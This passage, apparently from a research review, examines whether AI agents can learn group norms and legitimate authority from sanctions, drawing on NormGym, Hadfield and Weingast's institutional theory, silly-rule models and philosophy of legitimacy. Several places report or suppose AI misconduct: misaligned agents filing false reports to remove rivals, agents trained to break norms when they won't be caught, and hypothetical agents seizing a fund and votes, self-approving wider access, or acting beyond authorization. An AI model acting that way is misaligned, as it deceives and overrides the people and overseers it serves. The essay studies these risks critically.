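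One of the four modules edits each message to match the way the other agents write, without stating a rule. Another writes down a rule and then applies it. A third estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm is and whether that agent is enforcing it. The last compares messages that got answers with messages that got none. All four helped, but how much they helped depended heavily on the model each one ran on. Modules that ran on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 68.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 35 percent for those on two smaller models. It was fairly easy to follow a norm that required adding a symbol, but hard to follow one that required using a word an exact number of times.

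Memory alone may have failed for a simpler reason than a missing component. The newcomer's instructions didn't mention norms and told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. But the instructions for three of the modules said that the other agents were following some rule or convention, and those for the fourth told it to match the others' style. Claude Sonnet may have been capable of working out the norm but unaware that there was one. NormGym doesn't test this either, because its instructions say that a social norm may apply and explain what the red cross means. Its models therefore had much less to work out about sanctions than an agent in the cooperative, which won't be told that an unanswered email is a punishment.

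### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. For example, one might write entirely in lowercase while the other used exclamation marks everywhere. A newcomer could ignore these habits without being excluded, but the modules copied them anyway, and those that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module correctly inferred this, but also wrongly inferred that every message must contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

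Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they think this is the proper way to do things, but they copy less when copying has a downside. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its modules knew about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply for nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept following the norm. The drop was generally largest for the modules that had copied most before, which suggests they were still copying.

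NormGym produced a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm and still scored 100 percent on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, each of which forbade using a particular door. In one, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

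This test also shows why sanctions matter. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that agents could identify norms by looking for collective behavior that individual desires don't explain. The pauses in NormGym fit that description, because everybody pauses and nobody gains by it. The only evidence that the pauses aren't a norm is that an agent can skip them without receiving a red cross.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every habit the newcomer copied. In NormGym, a model that needlessly copied everyone's pauses would still get a full score as long as it finished its errands and obeyed the real norm. Claude Opus 5's guesses included many spurious rules, which suggests that the best models in NormGym also read too much into what they saw.

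GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the models that ran the modules, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. But greater capability didn't reduce copying within the debate study, where Gemma 4 31B was the best at following norms and copied a great deal.

It probably also matters how clearly a sanction shows which behavior caused it. A red cross appears immediately after one move, but "No response." follows a whole message. That message may lack the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and any of these omissions could explain the silence. The newcomer could have ruled some of them out by noticing that the other two agents had different habits and still answered each other. It could also have left out one habit at a time to see whether it still got an answer. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether the group would still have punished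 a message if one feature of it had been different.

A strong model and a visible sanction may both be necessary. The small models in NormGym learned almost nothing even though every red cross was visible to them, while Claude Sonnet, a strong model, failed when the only sanction was an unexplained silence. Neither study tested the same model with both kinds of sanction, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

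### Why sanctions are a poor guide to the abuse of power

Both test communities punish every violation by the newcomer at once, and nobody in them can prevent a punishment. Abuse of power can go unpunished or be punished late, and people can sometimes block the punishment. The cooperative may remove only one board member in a decade over proxy forms, and only after an auditor discovers what happened three years earlier. By then, the board member has done hundreds of other things that might have annoyed people. An agent that struggles to explain a red cross from the previous step has little chance of connecting the removal to the proxies unless somebody states the reason.

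Evidence from sanctions is even scarcer when a norm works well. If every treasurer obeys the rule against borrowing from the repair fund, the agent will never see anyone punished for breaking it. Vinitsky and colleagues had the same worry when they froze their classifiers.

People with power can also stop others from punishing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that even formal law depends on people choosing to enforce it, and fails if police won't arrest, judges won't rule and voters won't remove anyone from office. Suppose a treasurer controls who gets repairs, and members are afraid to complain. The chance that they object when she breaks a real rule might fall from 0.8 to 0.1. Three violations without an objection should then hardly affect the agent's belief in the rule. But an agent that didn't know members were afraid would still assume a chance of 0.8. Its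 odds that the rule exists would fall by a factor of about 107, and it would learn that powerful people are allowed to do whatever they get away with.

Agents can also use sanctions against rivals that have broken no rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let AI agents in three competitive simulations report one another for breaking rules, and any report removed the accused agent. In two of the simulations, misaligned agents filed so many false reports that well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as misbehaving ones. A learner that assumed every removed agent had broken a rule would conclude that honest competition was forbidden.

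The most useful sanctions may come early, before anyone has enough power to prevent them. According to the Knight essay, anthropologists largely agree that the earliest human societies disapproved of "big-man" behavior, and small bands of foragers enforce their norms through mockery and criticism in group discussion. In the cooperative, members might laugh at a meeting when the treasurer starts to call herself the director. Such signals are more frequent than removals from office, but they are vague and easy to miss, and the models did worst on signals of that kind.

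Language models are trained on many accounts of theft, fraud and rigged votes. A model can probably learn from these accounts, without observing any sanctions, that it shouldn't use a stolen password. Both studies used invented norms to exclude this knowledge, so their results don't show that current models are ignorant about power. The results matter more for local rules, such as whether members of a particular cooperative tolerate someone collecting proxies along with the routine paperwork.

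For rules like that, learning mainly from one's own violations is dangerous. In the café, the newcomer loses 20 points for a mistake and can try again. In the cooperative, the agent would have to collect the proxies to find out whether the members object. If the plan worked, the agent would control both the fund and the votes, and the members might no longer be able to punish it. It would then see no sanction and could conclude that it had done nothing wrong.

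## What arbitrary rules and shared institutions contribute

If the agent gained control of both the fund and the votes, one household could do little. Forty households could stop paying into the fund or refuse to recognize the agent's decisions. But each would have to expect the others to join in, and they would have to agree on what the agent had done wrong. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, built a theory of norms around these two problems.

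### Why members punish the same acts

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked whether a group could deter wrongdoing without police or any other central enforcer. Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money in a way that one of the buyers would consider cheating. Cheating still pays if only that buyer stops buying for a while, but not if both do.

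The buyers have trouble organizing this boycott. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so neither the seller nor the other buyer can tell when a boycott is due. Boycotting also means giving up trade with the seller, and both buyers would rather keep buying, since the cheated buyer's money is already gone and the other buyer has lost nothing.

A classification institution, such as a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, settles the disagreement by publicly declaring which conduct is wrongful. It doesn't need any means of forcing people to obey. The buyers' reluctance to punish is harder to overcome. Hadfield and Weingast argue that when a buyer doesn't join a boycott, people infer that she no longer finds the institution worth supporting and that joint boycotts are over, so the seller goes back to cheating. To keep the arrangement going, each buyer therefore punishes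 wrongs done to the other. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently as long as the others do their part.

Suppose two households in the cooperative hire the same builder every month. Each job costs a household 60 euros and is worth 100, but the builder botches one job in five so badly that it is worth nothing. On average a household gains 20 euros a month, so boycotting the builder for a month costs it 20 euros. If the institution condemns half of the jobs that the household considers botched, deterring those is worth 10 euros a month, and the boycott pays for itself in two months. If the institution condemns only one in twenty, it takes twenty months. A household can therefore support an institution that often disagrees with it, unless the institution hardly ever condemns the jobs that the household considers botched.

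On this theory, a written rule is a norm only if people act on it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes the rule of law as an equilibrium that arises from institutions, beliefs and behavior together. It contrasts this view with two decades of largely failed aid projects, which tended to treat the rule of law as a set of institutions to install. Similarly, an agent that has memorized the cooperative's bylaws still doesn't know whether anyone would act if the treasurer ignored them.

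### What keeps such an institution in place

Because members enforce the institution's decisions voluntarily, it has to remain useful to them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this requires several attributes, which legal philosophers also associate with the rule of law:

| Attribute | What it means | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can use rules and past decisions to predict new ones | Members can't judge whether the institution will serve them |
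| Stability | Today's decisions are a good guide to tomorrow's | Punishing now protects little later |
| Clarity and uniqueness | Each case has one authoritative answer | A neighbor who fails to punish may have given up on the institution or just read the case differently |
| Neutrality | The answer doesn't depend on who gives it | Members have to guess at the judge's interests |
| Universality | The institution covers wrongs against everyone whose help the group needs in punishing | The people it ignores stop helping |
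| Openness | Members can present their own circumstances and arguments | The institution overlooks interests that only they know about |

Hadfield and Weingast prove that an equilibrium of this kind can exist, but they don't show how a group would reach one. Their arguments for some attributes, such as neutrality, are also less formal than the proof.

In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) added that an institution is authoritative only because everyone expects everyone else to consult it. If the secretary and the treasurer each kept a list of valid resolutions, the agent would need to know which list the members would act on, which might not be the better-written one.

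### Why groups keep rules that seem pointless

A household that thinks its neighbors have stopped enforcing the rules has less reason to pay into the repair fund, even if it is mistaken. It could wait to see what happens when somebody steals from the fund, but the fund could lose a lot of money that way. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that silly rules, like those NormGym uses as test material, let members find out with less to lose.

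Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A cold arrow would presumably work just as well, and an AI system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out most of this work. But the practices are rules. The Awá mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

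In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, two group members meet a third person who has a chance to break a rule. One member is the possible victim and the other is a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small amount by signaling that they are punishers, and the third person obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the third person obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members can leave the group for a payoff of 0, so apart from the loss from signaling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

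Nobody knows the true share of punishers. Each member starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers, and adds to these counts at every meeting. Her estimate of the chance that the next bystander will punish is:

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A confident member might start with counts of 30 and 20, and an unsure one with 1.2 and 0.8, so both estimates are 0.6. If the next bystander is not a punisher, the confident member's estimate falls only to 0.59, but the unsure member's falls to 0.4, and she may leave a group that is worth staying in. If she had first seen nine bystanders to dress code violations, six of them punishers, her estimate after seeing the same non-punisher would be 0.6. The dress code violations did her no harm, but she learned as much about her neighbors from them as she would have from violations of an important rule.

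In the model, people can learn about large rules from small ones because a punisher punishes every violation of either kind. Real people may enforce a dress code strictly but tolerate embezzlement. The less the same people enforce both kinds of rule, the less anyone can infer from a dress code about whether the repair fund is safe.

### When silly rules are worth their cost

In the model, silly rules have no downside if punishers lose nothing by showing that they are punishers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a member's loss from not knowing the true share of punishers approaches zero as silly rules come to govern nearly all interactions. The interactions governed by silly rules are added to the important ones, which arise as often as before.

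In the proof, a member watches for a while and then decides permanently whether to stay. If a fraction $d$ of interactions involve silly rules, she watches $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions, of which $\sqrt{1-d}$ are important on average. When $d$ is 0.99, she watches 10 interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important. When $d$ is 0.9999, she watches 100, and the average falls to 0.01. So when $d$ is close enough to 1, she can learn almost everything about her neighbors with very little risk.

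Signaling usually requires some sacrifice, so the researchers also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. In every scenario, members initially expected about 60 percent of bystanders to punish.

| Scenario | True share of punishers | Members' confidence | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | High | More groups shrink or collapse |
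| False alarm | 60% | Low | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the false-alarm scenario, about 75 percent of the groups in which silly rules governed 90 percent of interactions survived 250 time steps, with an average of about 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster collapse in the third scenario as a benefit, because members of a group that no longer enforces its important rules are better off leaving.

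Silly rules are therefore useful when members are unsure whether to trust one another, but a waste when they have good reason to. The signaling cost also has to be low. Among stable groups, a cost of just 0.02, compared with the 1 point at stake in an important interaction, was enough to make those with many silly rules collapse rapidly.

### Learning to punish with a harmless taboo

Silly rules may also give people practice at enforcement. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using artificial agents that had to learn everything from scratch. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

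Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colors in a grid world. A berry was normally worth 4 points, but one color was poisonous. An agent that ate it noticed nothing for 100 steps, after which every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to work out which color was poisonous.

The agents could also hit each other with a beam, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the color the others saw, and whoever hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In the third, eating one harmless berry marked an agent in the same way.

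Köster and colleagues measured enforcement by counting hits on marked agents and mistaken hits on unmarked ones. They measured compliance by recording how many taboo berries the agents ate and how long the agents spent marked or poisoned. They also tracked the group's total reward, including losses from punishment.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first became better at punishing and only then stopped eating the forbidden berry. Groups with the extra, harmless taboo broke the rules more at first, since they had two kinds of forbidden berry to eat. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than the groups with one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned throughout training. Some groups with one taboo went back to hitting innocent agents after learning not to, which didn't happen in groups with two.

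The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The advantage was clearest in the third and fourth of ten training periods. It may have disappeared later because enforcing a useless rule itself reduces reward. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

This experiment supports a different explanation of why silly rules help. In the earlier model, members could learn from silly rules who else would punish, whereas here the rules gave agents more chances to learn how to punish. The experiment doesn't test Hadfield and Weingast's explanation of why anyone would punish when doing so leaves them worse off, because the designers rewarded agents for punishing the right targets. The designers also chose the taboos, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would come to have a silly rule.

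### What an efficient agent might remove

Procedures that limit power often look pointless. Suppose a second board member has to countersign every payment a cooperative makes, even for light bulbs, and nobody can remember her refusing. An agent the board asked to streamline the accounts might well drop the requirement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether large numbers of artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would have the same effect as reducing the number of silly rules, which is to give people fewer chances to see how bystanders react. Their paper doesn't discuss quorums, countersignatures or limits on power, so applying the idea to those is an inference from their model.

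If the treasurer makes 100 payments a year, the countersignature gives members 100 chances to see whether she still accepts a check on her power and whether her colleague still insists on it. Without the countersignature, they might learn nothing until money went missing. If the simulations apply here, members would also be slower to notice that the limits had lapsed, and quicker to give up on limits that still held, for example after a false rumor.

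A quorum or countersignature rule is rarely silly in the strict sense, because a countersignature can stop a fraud and a quorum stops 14 households from deciding for 40. The arbitrary part is usually a detail, such as requiring 20 households rather than 19, or applying the rule to payments too small to be worth stealing. An agent that judged each use of a procedure by its immediate benefit would miss what people learn from routine uses about whether the procedure will be followed when more is at stake.

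Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, treating every rule as equally important. If following all the rules would mean giving up a lot, they think an AI system should compromise on the silly ones first. In an emergency like the burst pipe, the agent could reasonably pay the plumber first and ask for the countersignature in the morning, because one open exception removes much less information than abolishing the procedure would.

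Machines that comply perfectly could also weaken the signal. In the model, a signal is informative because punishers give something up to send it and others don't. If software countersigned every payment automatically, a signature would no longer show that a person had looked and could have refused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether silly rules might lose some of their value as signals once robots learn and enforce them. People can exploit the signal too. A treasurer who planned to take over the fund might follow every minor formality so that nobody worried about serious violations.

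### Agents that look to an authority

A newcomer could learn a group's rules much faster by finding the institution that its members follow. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent built on a language model could do this. The agent joins a simulated farming village with five kinds of fruit to harvest. Chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick, but the villagers may follow one chieftain and ignore the others, or ignore the only chieftain. The villagers criticize anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

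The agent has a component that predicts whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticize a possible action. It gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the villagers'. In a village with several chieftains, an agent with this component picked the right fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setting, while an agent without it often failed to settle on the right one. In a village that ignored its only chieftain, the agent without the component kept following her instructions despite the criticism. The agent with the component almost entirely stopped when there were five other villagers, but it still tended to obey her when there was only one.

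This is a simple version of finding out whose decisions count, which the cooperative's agent would also have to do. But each setting had only three trials, and the other villagers followed fixed scripts. The method also identifies only the person whose decisions best predict criticism. If the villagers had criticized people out of fear of one chieftain, the agent would still have learned to follow that chieftain.

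Hadfield's lab has also studied what happens when every agent is still learning. *Altared Environments* puts 16 agents in a berry field like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used, where everyone does best if they all plant the same color. An "altar" in the center shows the approved color, and an agent that steps on it remembers what it saw. Agents gain 10 points for punishing someone who hasn't planted that color and lose 10 for punishing someone who has. A second version keeps these rewards but removes the altar, so the rule is hidden. In a third, agents can punish anyone without gaining or losing points.

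Agents with the altar earned the most from berries after subtracting the penalties they received. Under both the altar and the hidden rule, more than 95 percent of the field ended up a single color, but with the hidden rule more agents planted the wrong color or didn't plant at all. Agents with the hidden rule also largely stopped punishing once the field was nearly uniform, while agents with the altar kept punishing those that didn't contribute. When no rule governed punishment, the agents never settled on a color.

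The altar always showed red, however, so an agent could have learned to punish anyone who didn't plant red without learning that the altar made red the right color. A better test of whether agents had learned to consult an institution would be to change the altar's color and see whether they changed what they punished. The researchers propose to study altars whose content changes and multiple altars that conflict.

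### Institutions built for AI agents

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence in an essay that also proposes a research agenda for applying these ideas to democracy. They argue that a democracy depends on what they call the democratic matrix, the everyday decisions and reactions through which people uphold its norms. AI agents will soon make many of those decisions. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges it to drop one that opposed the official's re-election. If the agent complies, it helps the official abuse power, even though its task was only to find good prices.

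They therefore want agents to help enforce norms as well as follow them, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. Otherwise, as AI agents replace human business partners, people and companies would have less reason to obey laws that depend on such pressure. But in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, misaligned agents got rivals removed with false reports, and agents that punish on accusation alone could be exploited in the same way.

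The agenda proposes Model Specification Institutions to tell agents what to enforce. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write standards for AI behavior and classify examples. An agent could train on those examples, or send a difficult case to the institution and get an answer before acting. A retailers' association might use such an institution to settle whether its members' agents may respond to political pressure when choosing suppliers. The people who run these institutions would be selected by democratic procedures, not by AI companies.

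Such an institution would have to judge agents by more than the written rules. To identify real violations in their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt told a language model to consider only the listed norms and an agent's recent actions. A model with those instructions would probably clear the agent that collected 25 unread proxies, since the bylaws allow proxies.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Model Specification Institutions among the mechanisms worth designing, but says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt fast enough to use them.

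The agenda also distinguishes an agent that is good at avoiding punishment from one that can be trusted. It would measure trustworthiness by counting the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in the group's equilibrium, whether or not anyone would catch it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training can't be relied on to produce agents that pass this test. Training is likely to teach an agent to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain, and to break the norm whenever the gain is large enough. The paper concludes that for the most important norms, designers should remove the forbidden actions from an agent's options.

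Model Specification Institutions could also become a source of power. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution that stops serving its members loses their help, which limits what it can do. Agents that automatically enforced whatever the institution decided would remove that limit. Whoever captured the institution could then redirect millions of agents at once without persuading anyone. This is an inference from the model, but it suggests that agents should also monitor whether people still support the institution's decisions. The agenda asks for agents that can do this.

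### Enforcement can stabilize bad rules

Group punishment can keep almost any rule in place, including a harmful one. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". If members punish everyone who breaks a rule, and also everyone who fails to punish, each of them may do best to go along with a rule they all dislike. Köster and colleagues' agents earned the same reward for enforcing either taboo, so they would presumably have learned to enforce a ban on a nourishing berry just as well.

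Hadfield and Weingast's theory offers some protection, because an institution has to serve the people who do the punishing. But it doesn't have to serve anyone else. They acknowledge that if two members of an elite can punish effectively without a peasant's help, the institution can ignore wrongs against the peasant. Similarly, the owners of flats in the cooperative might enforce a rule that tenants may not see the accounts. The rule could be general, clear and stable, and a neutral secretary could apply it the same way to every tenant.

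People are also protected if they can leave. In the silly-rules model, members can leave a group without losing anything, and they do so once they expect to be worse off by staying. A tenant with nowhere else to live can't leave, so the rule could last as long as the owners wanted it.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add further conditions for a democratic order, including that its institutions respect everyone's equal worth and answer to the people they govern. These conditions come from democratic values, and an equilibrium can be stable without meeting them. Showing that the owners' rule is stable therefore does not show that it is justified. An agent that learned only from sanctions would have no reason to ask whether the rule is justified, because the tenants have no effective way to punish the owners.

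## Whether accepted norms can justify power

An agent that had learned the building's norms perfectly would help the owners keep the accounts from the tenants. To conclude that it was right to do so, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The agent learns which ways of gaining and using power the group accepts.
2. What the group accepts determines who is entitled to power.
3. So the agent knows who is entitled to power.

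Current systems often fail to learn what a group accepts. Even if a future system learned this perfectly, the conclusion would still depend on the second premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what "entitled" means. If it means that the group regards someone as entitled, the premise is true by definition. If it means that the group's rules give someone a position, the premise is also true, because a person can be the cooperative's treasurer only under rules that the cooperative uses. But the tenants object that the owners aren't justified in having this power, whatever the rules are. If "entitled" means justified in this way, the premise is a moral claim, and data about what the group accepts can't establish it.

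### Legitimacy as belief

Weber's account fits the descriptive reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people accept authority mainly because of tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in legality. A member of the cooperative might accept the treasurer because her family has always kept the books, because she is inspiring, or because the minutes show that she won the vote. Weber wanted to explain why some social orders last, and he thought people's belief in an order makes it more stable than habit or self-interest does. An agent could use his account to predict whether members will accept a new treasurer, but not to work out whether they should.

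The political theorist David Beetham revised this account in 1991. He held that power is legitimate if "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people involved, not simply because they believe it is legitimate. Suppose every household thinks that the agent won control of the repair fund properly and that a proxy should reflect what the member wants. If 25 members signed their proxy forms without reading them, and nobody has found out, the agent's control is legitimate by Weber's test but not by Beetham's. A learner could apply Beetham's test by comparing how someone gained power with the standards people hold, instead of counting how many people approve.

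Beetham's test still takes those standards as given. If the owners sincerely believed that tenants can't be trusted with financial information, they could justify their rule by their own beliefs, but not by the tenants' beliefs. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that political institutions often lack legitimacy from the point of view of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust.

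### What else might justify power

John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. A learner can look for consent more easily than for justice, since people often consent by voting or signing something. But David Hume objected that almost all actual states began in violence, not agreement. Locke also thought that a government that violates natural law, the moral law he believed binds everyone even without a state, is illegitimate even if people consented to it.

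Other philosophers base legitimacy on fair procedures. On participatory accounts, which draw on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a decision is legitimate only if everyone relevant could take part as an equal in making it. An agent could check some of this by finding out who received notice of a meeting and who could speak and vote.

John Rawls required public justification, by which he meant that political power is legitimate only when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. An agent can't observe this directly, because it depends on what people could endorse, not what they do endorse. A common objection is that people disagree so deeply about morality and religion that either "reasonable" has to exclude many of them or very little power passes the test.

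Joseph Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons you already have better than deciding for yourself would. By this standard, a member who knows nothing about roofs should probably follow the surveyor. But a capable AI system might also easily meet the standard. If the agent were better at budgeting than anyone in the building, the same reasoning might give it authority over the fund without a vote. Scott Hershovitz criticized Raz on the grounds that a democracy has no sharp division between those who make binding decisions and those who are bound by them. An expert who takes over the budget decision removes the members from their role in making it, even if the budget improves.

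### Two test cases

Suppose a firm requires two managers to approve any purchase above 10,000 euros, but for years the buyers have entered the second manager's approval themselves. New staff learn to do this in their first week, and colleagues complain about anyone who delays a delivery by waiting for a real approval. The practice is therefore a norm within the purchasing department, and an AI purchasing agent that learned it could approve its own request for wider access to the firm's accounts the same way.

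Now imagine a regime that took over a country by force and that people obey because the police arrest anyone who doesn't. The accounts of legitimacy treat the two cases as follows:

| Account | Falsified approvals | Rule by fear |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The staff accept the practice, but the owners accept the purchases only because they think the approvals are real | Not legitimate if people obey only from fear |
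| Consent | The owners agreed to purchases that two managers had approved, which these aren't | Legitimate only if a promise to obey a threatening power counts as consent |
| Participation | The practice excludes one of the two people who should decide | The people subject to the regime have no say in it |
| Public justification | The staff can't defend to the owners a practice they have to hide from them | The regime offers no reason to obey beyond avoiding punishment |

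The firm's owners could openly drop the second approval, and the same purchases would then be legitimate. The problem is therefore that the buyers pretend someone checked. An agent that learned only from the purchasing department could miss this, but it might still notice that staff knowingly give auditors false records. People who hide a practice from those it affects probably don't expect them to accept it.

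The regime is a problem for learners more than for Weber. He didn't count fearful obedience as belief, but an agent that treats obedience as acceptance would confuse the regime with a legitimate government, much as it might confuse Hart's gunman with a tax collector. Thomas Hobbes would have been less troubled. He thought that people could create a legitimate sovereign by promising to obey a power that threatened them, and that it remained legitimate as long as it protected them. On his account, effective authority is legitimate authority, so the second premise comes close to being true. But his account also implies that a conqueror who keeps order has nothing further to justify.

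Fear can also produce belief. If the regime controls the schools for fifty years, many people may come to support it sincerely. By Weber's test, the regime would then be legitimate, although the people never had a fair chance to judge it.

Deciding that a regime is illegitimate doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. Immanuel Kant thought citizens should obey even a ruler who was no longer legitimate, though they could criticize him publicly. Whether or not Kant was right, an AI system can distinguish refusing to help a regime gain more power from trying to overthrow it.

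### Whose acceptance counts

The philosopher Iason Gabriel asks what, or whose, values AI systems should align with. For norms about power, the answer can depend entirely on who counts as a member of the group. Suppose owners live in 26 of the cooperative's flats and tenants in the other 14. Twenty owner households support the rule that keeps the accounts closed, and the other 20 households want to open them. The rule has the support of 77 percent of owner households but only 50 percent of all households, which isn't a majority. The residents can't settle which figure matters by voting, because they would first have to decide whether the tenants may vote.

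The agent's designers might decide by accident whose norms count. If they train the agent on the minutes of owners' meetings, it will learn the owners' norms and mistake them for the whole building's.

One possible principle is to count everyone whose help the group needs to enforce its norms. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's theory of what keeps norms stable, but it excludes the tenants because they are weak. Another principle is to count everyone the norm affects. This includes the tenants, but also perhaps the builder, the neighbors and people who will move in later, and it doesn't settle how much say each should have.

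Groups also make claims on outsiders. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, give the example of indigenous communities that try to make developers negotiate under traditional land tenure. The community and the developers may disagree about who has authority over the land, and an agent that learned both sides' norms perfectly would then have two conflicting answers. National law might settle the question, as the statute on cooperatives overrides the bylaws, but the community may deny that the state ever acquired the right to decide.

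### How machines could keep bad norms going

Even when everyone in a group follows a norm, many of them may dislike it. Social scientists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people privately reject a norm but go along with it because they think others support it. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans tended to overestimate how many other white Americans supported strict racial segregation. A machine that learned from public behavior would also overestimate support for a norm, and if it then followed the norm, it would add to the false evidence. If most owners secretly wanted to open the accounts, each refusal by the agent would make the rule look more popular than it was.

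Norms that help a group can also treat some of its members unfairly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding work, to be asked to do it, and to agree when asked. An agent that assigned the cooperative's tasks by custom might keep asking women to write the minutes and men to negotiate contracts. That would affect who gained the experience and contacts that lead to office.

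An agent could also hinder reform, because the first people to abandon a bad norm look the same as people breaking a good one. If an owner shows a tenant the accounts and the agent reports the owner, other owners may decide not to do the same. But an agent that gave up a norm as soon as somebody broke it would be easy to manipulate. A treasurer could get it to accept borrowing from the repair fund by doing so once.

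These are reasons not to treat every norm as justified, but they don't show that a machine should override norms it judges to be bad. An agent that published the accounts on its own initiative would be using its access in a way nobody had authorized. It could instead tell the owners that the rule seems unfair, or decline to help enforce it, and still leave the decision to them.

### Fixed moral guard rails

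Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a system needs some moral principles that its training data can't change. The main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their abuse, so Microsoft withdrew it the same day. A system that learns all its norms from people will have good ones only if it happens to learn from good examples. Olson calls this epistemic luck, a term from philosophy.

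Olson would give the system a few abstract principles, such as one against harming people, and have it try to justify each learned norm by tracing it to one of them. Conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, generally can't be justified this way, and the system should learn them from other people. The system should reject a learned norm that conflicts with a principle.

Olson also proposes a test, adapted from research on how children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would first train a system on ordinary moral and conventional judgments, then on a second set that reverses them and adds exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. A good system would revise its judgments about the conventions but not about harm. In the cooperative, an agent should accept a change in the quorum from 20 households to 15, but it should still treat tricking members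 into handing over their votes as wrong, however many contrary examples it is trained on.

Guard rails would help in both test cases. A principle against deception would rule out the falsified approvals, and one against harm would rule out helping the regime arrest people. But many norms about power mix morality with convention. Taking the fund is theft only because the cooperative's conventions put it under someone else's control, so an agent with a firm principle against theft would still have to learn who controls what. And if the owners' rule deceives nobody and does no obvious harm, a short list of principles may not rule it out.

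Olson also acknowledges the objection that fixing the principles just gives the people who write them a higher status than the people who supply the data, and replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society. That is probably true, but more abstract principles are harder to apply, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm.

### Correct behavior and common behavior

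In *Learning Normativity*, Demski also denies that a system can learn norms just by learning how people behave, but doesn't start from fixed principles. Demski's main example is language. People make spelling mistakes, yet a child learns to treat them as mistakes and not as alternative spellings. Native speakers can usually recognize correct usage without being able to state all the rules. Their corrections help, but teachers make errors and dictionaries contain misprints, so a learner should be prepared to doubt any single piece of feedback.

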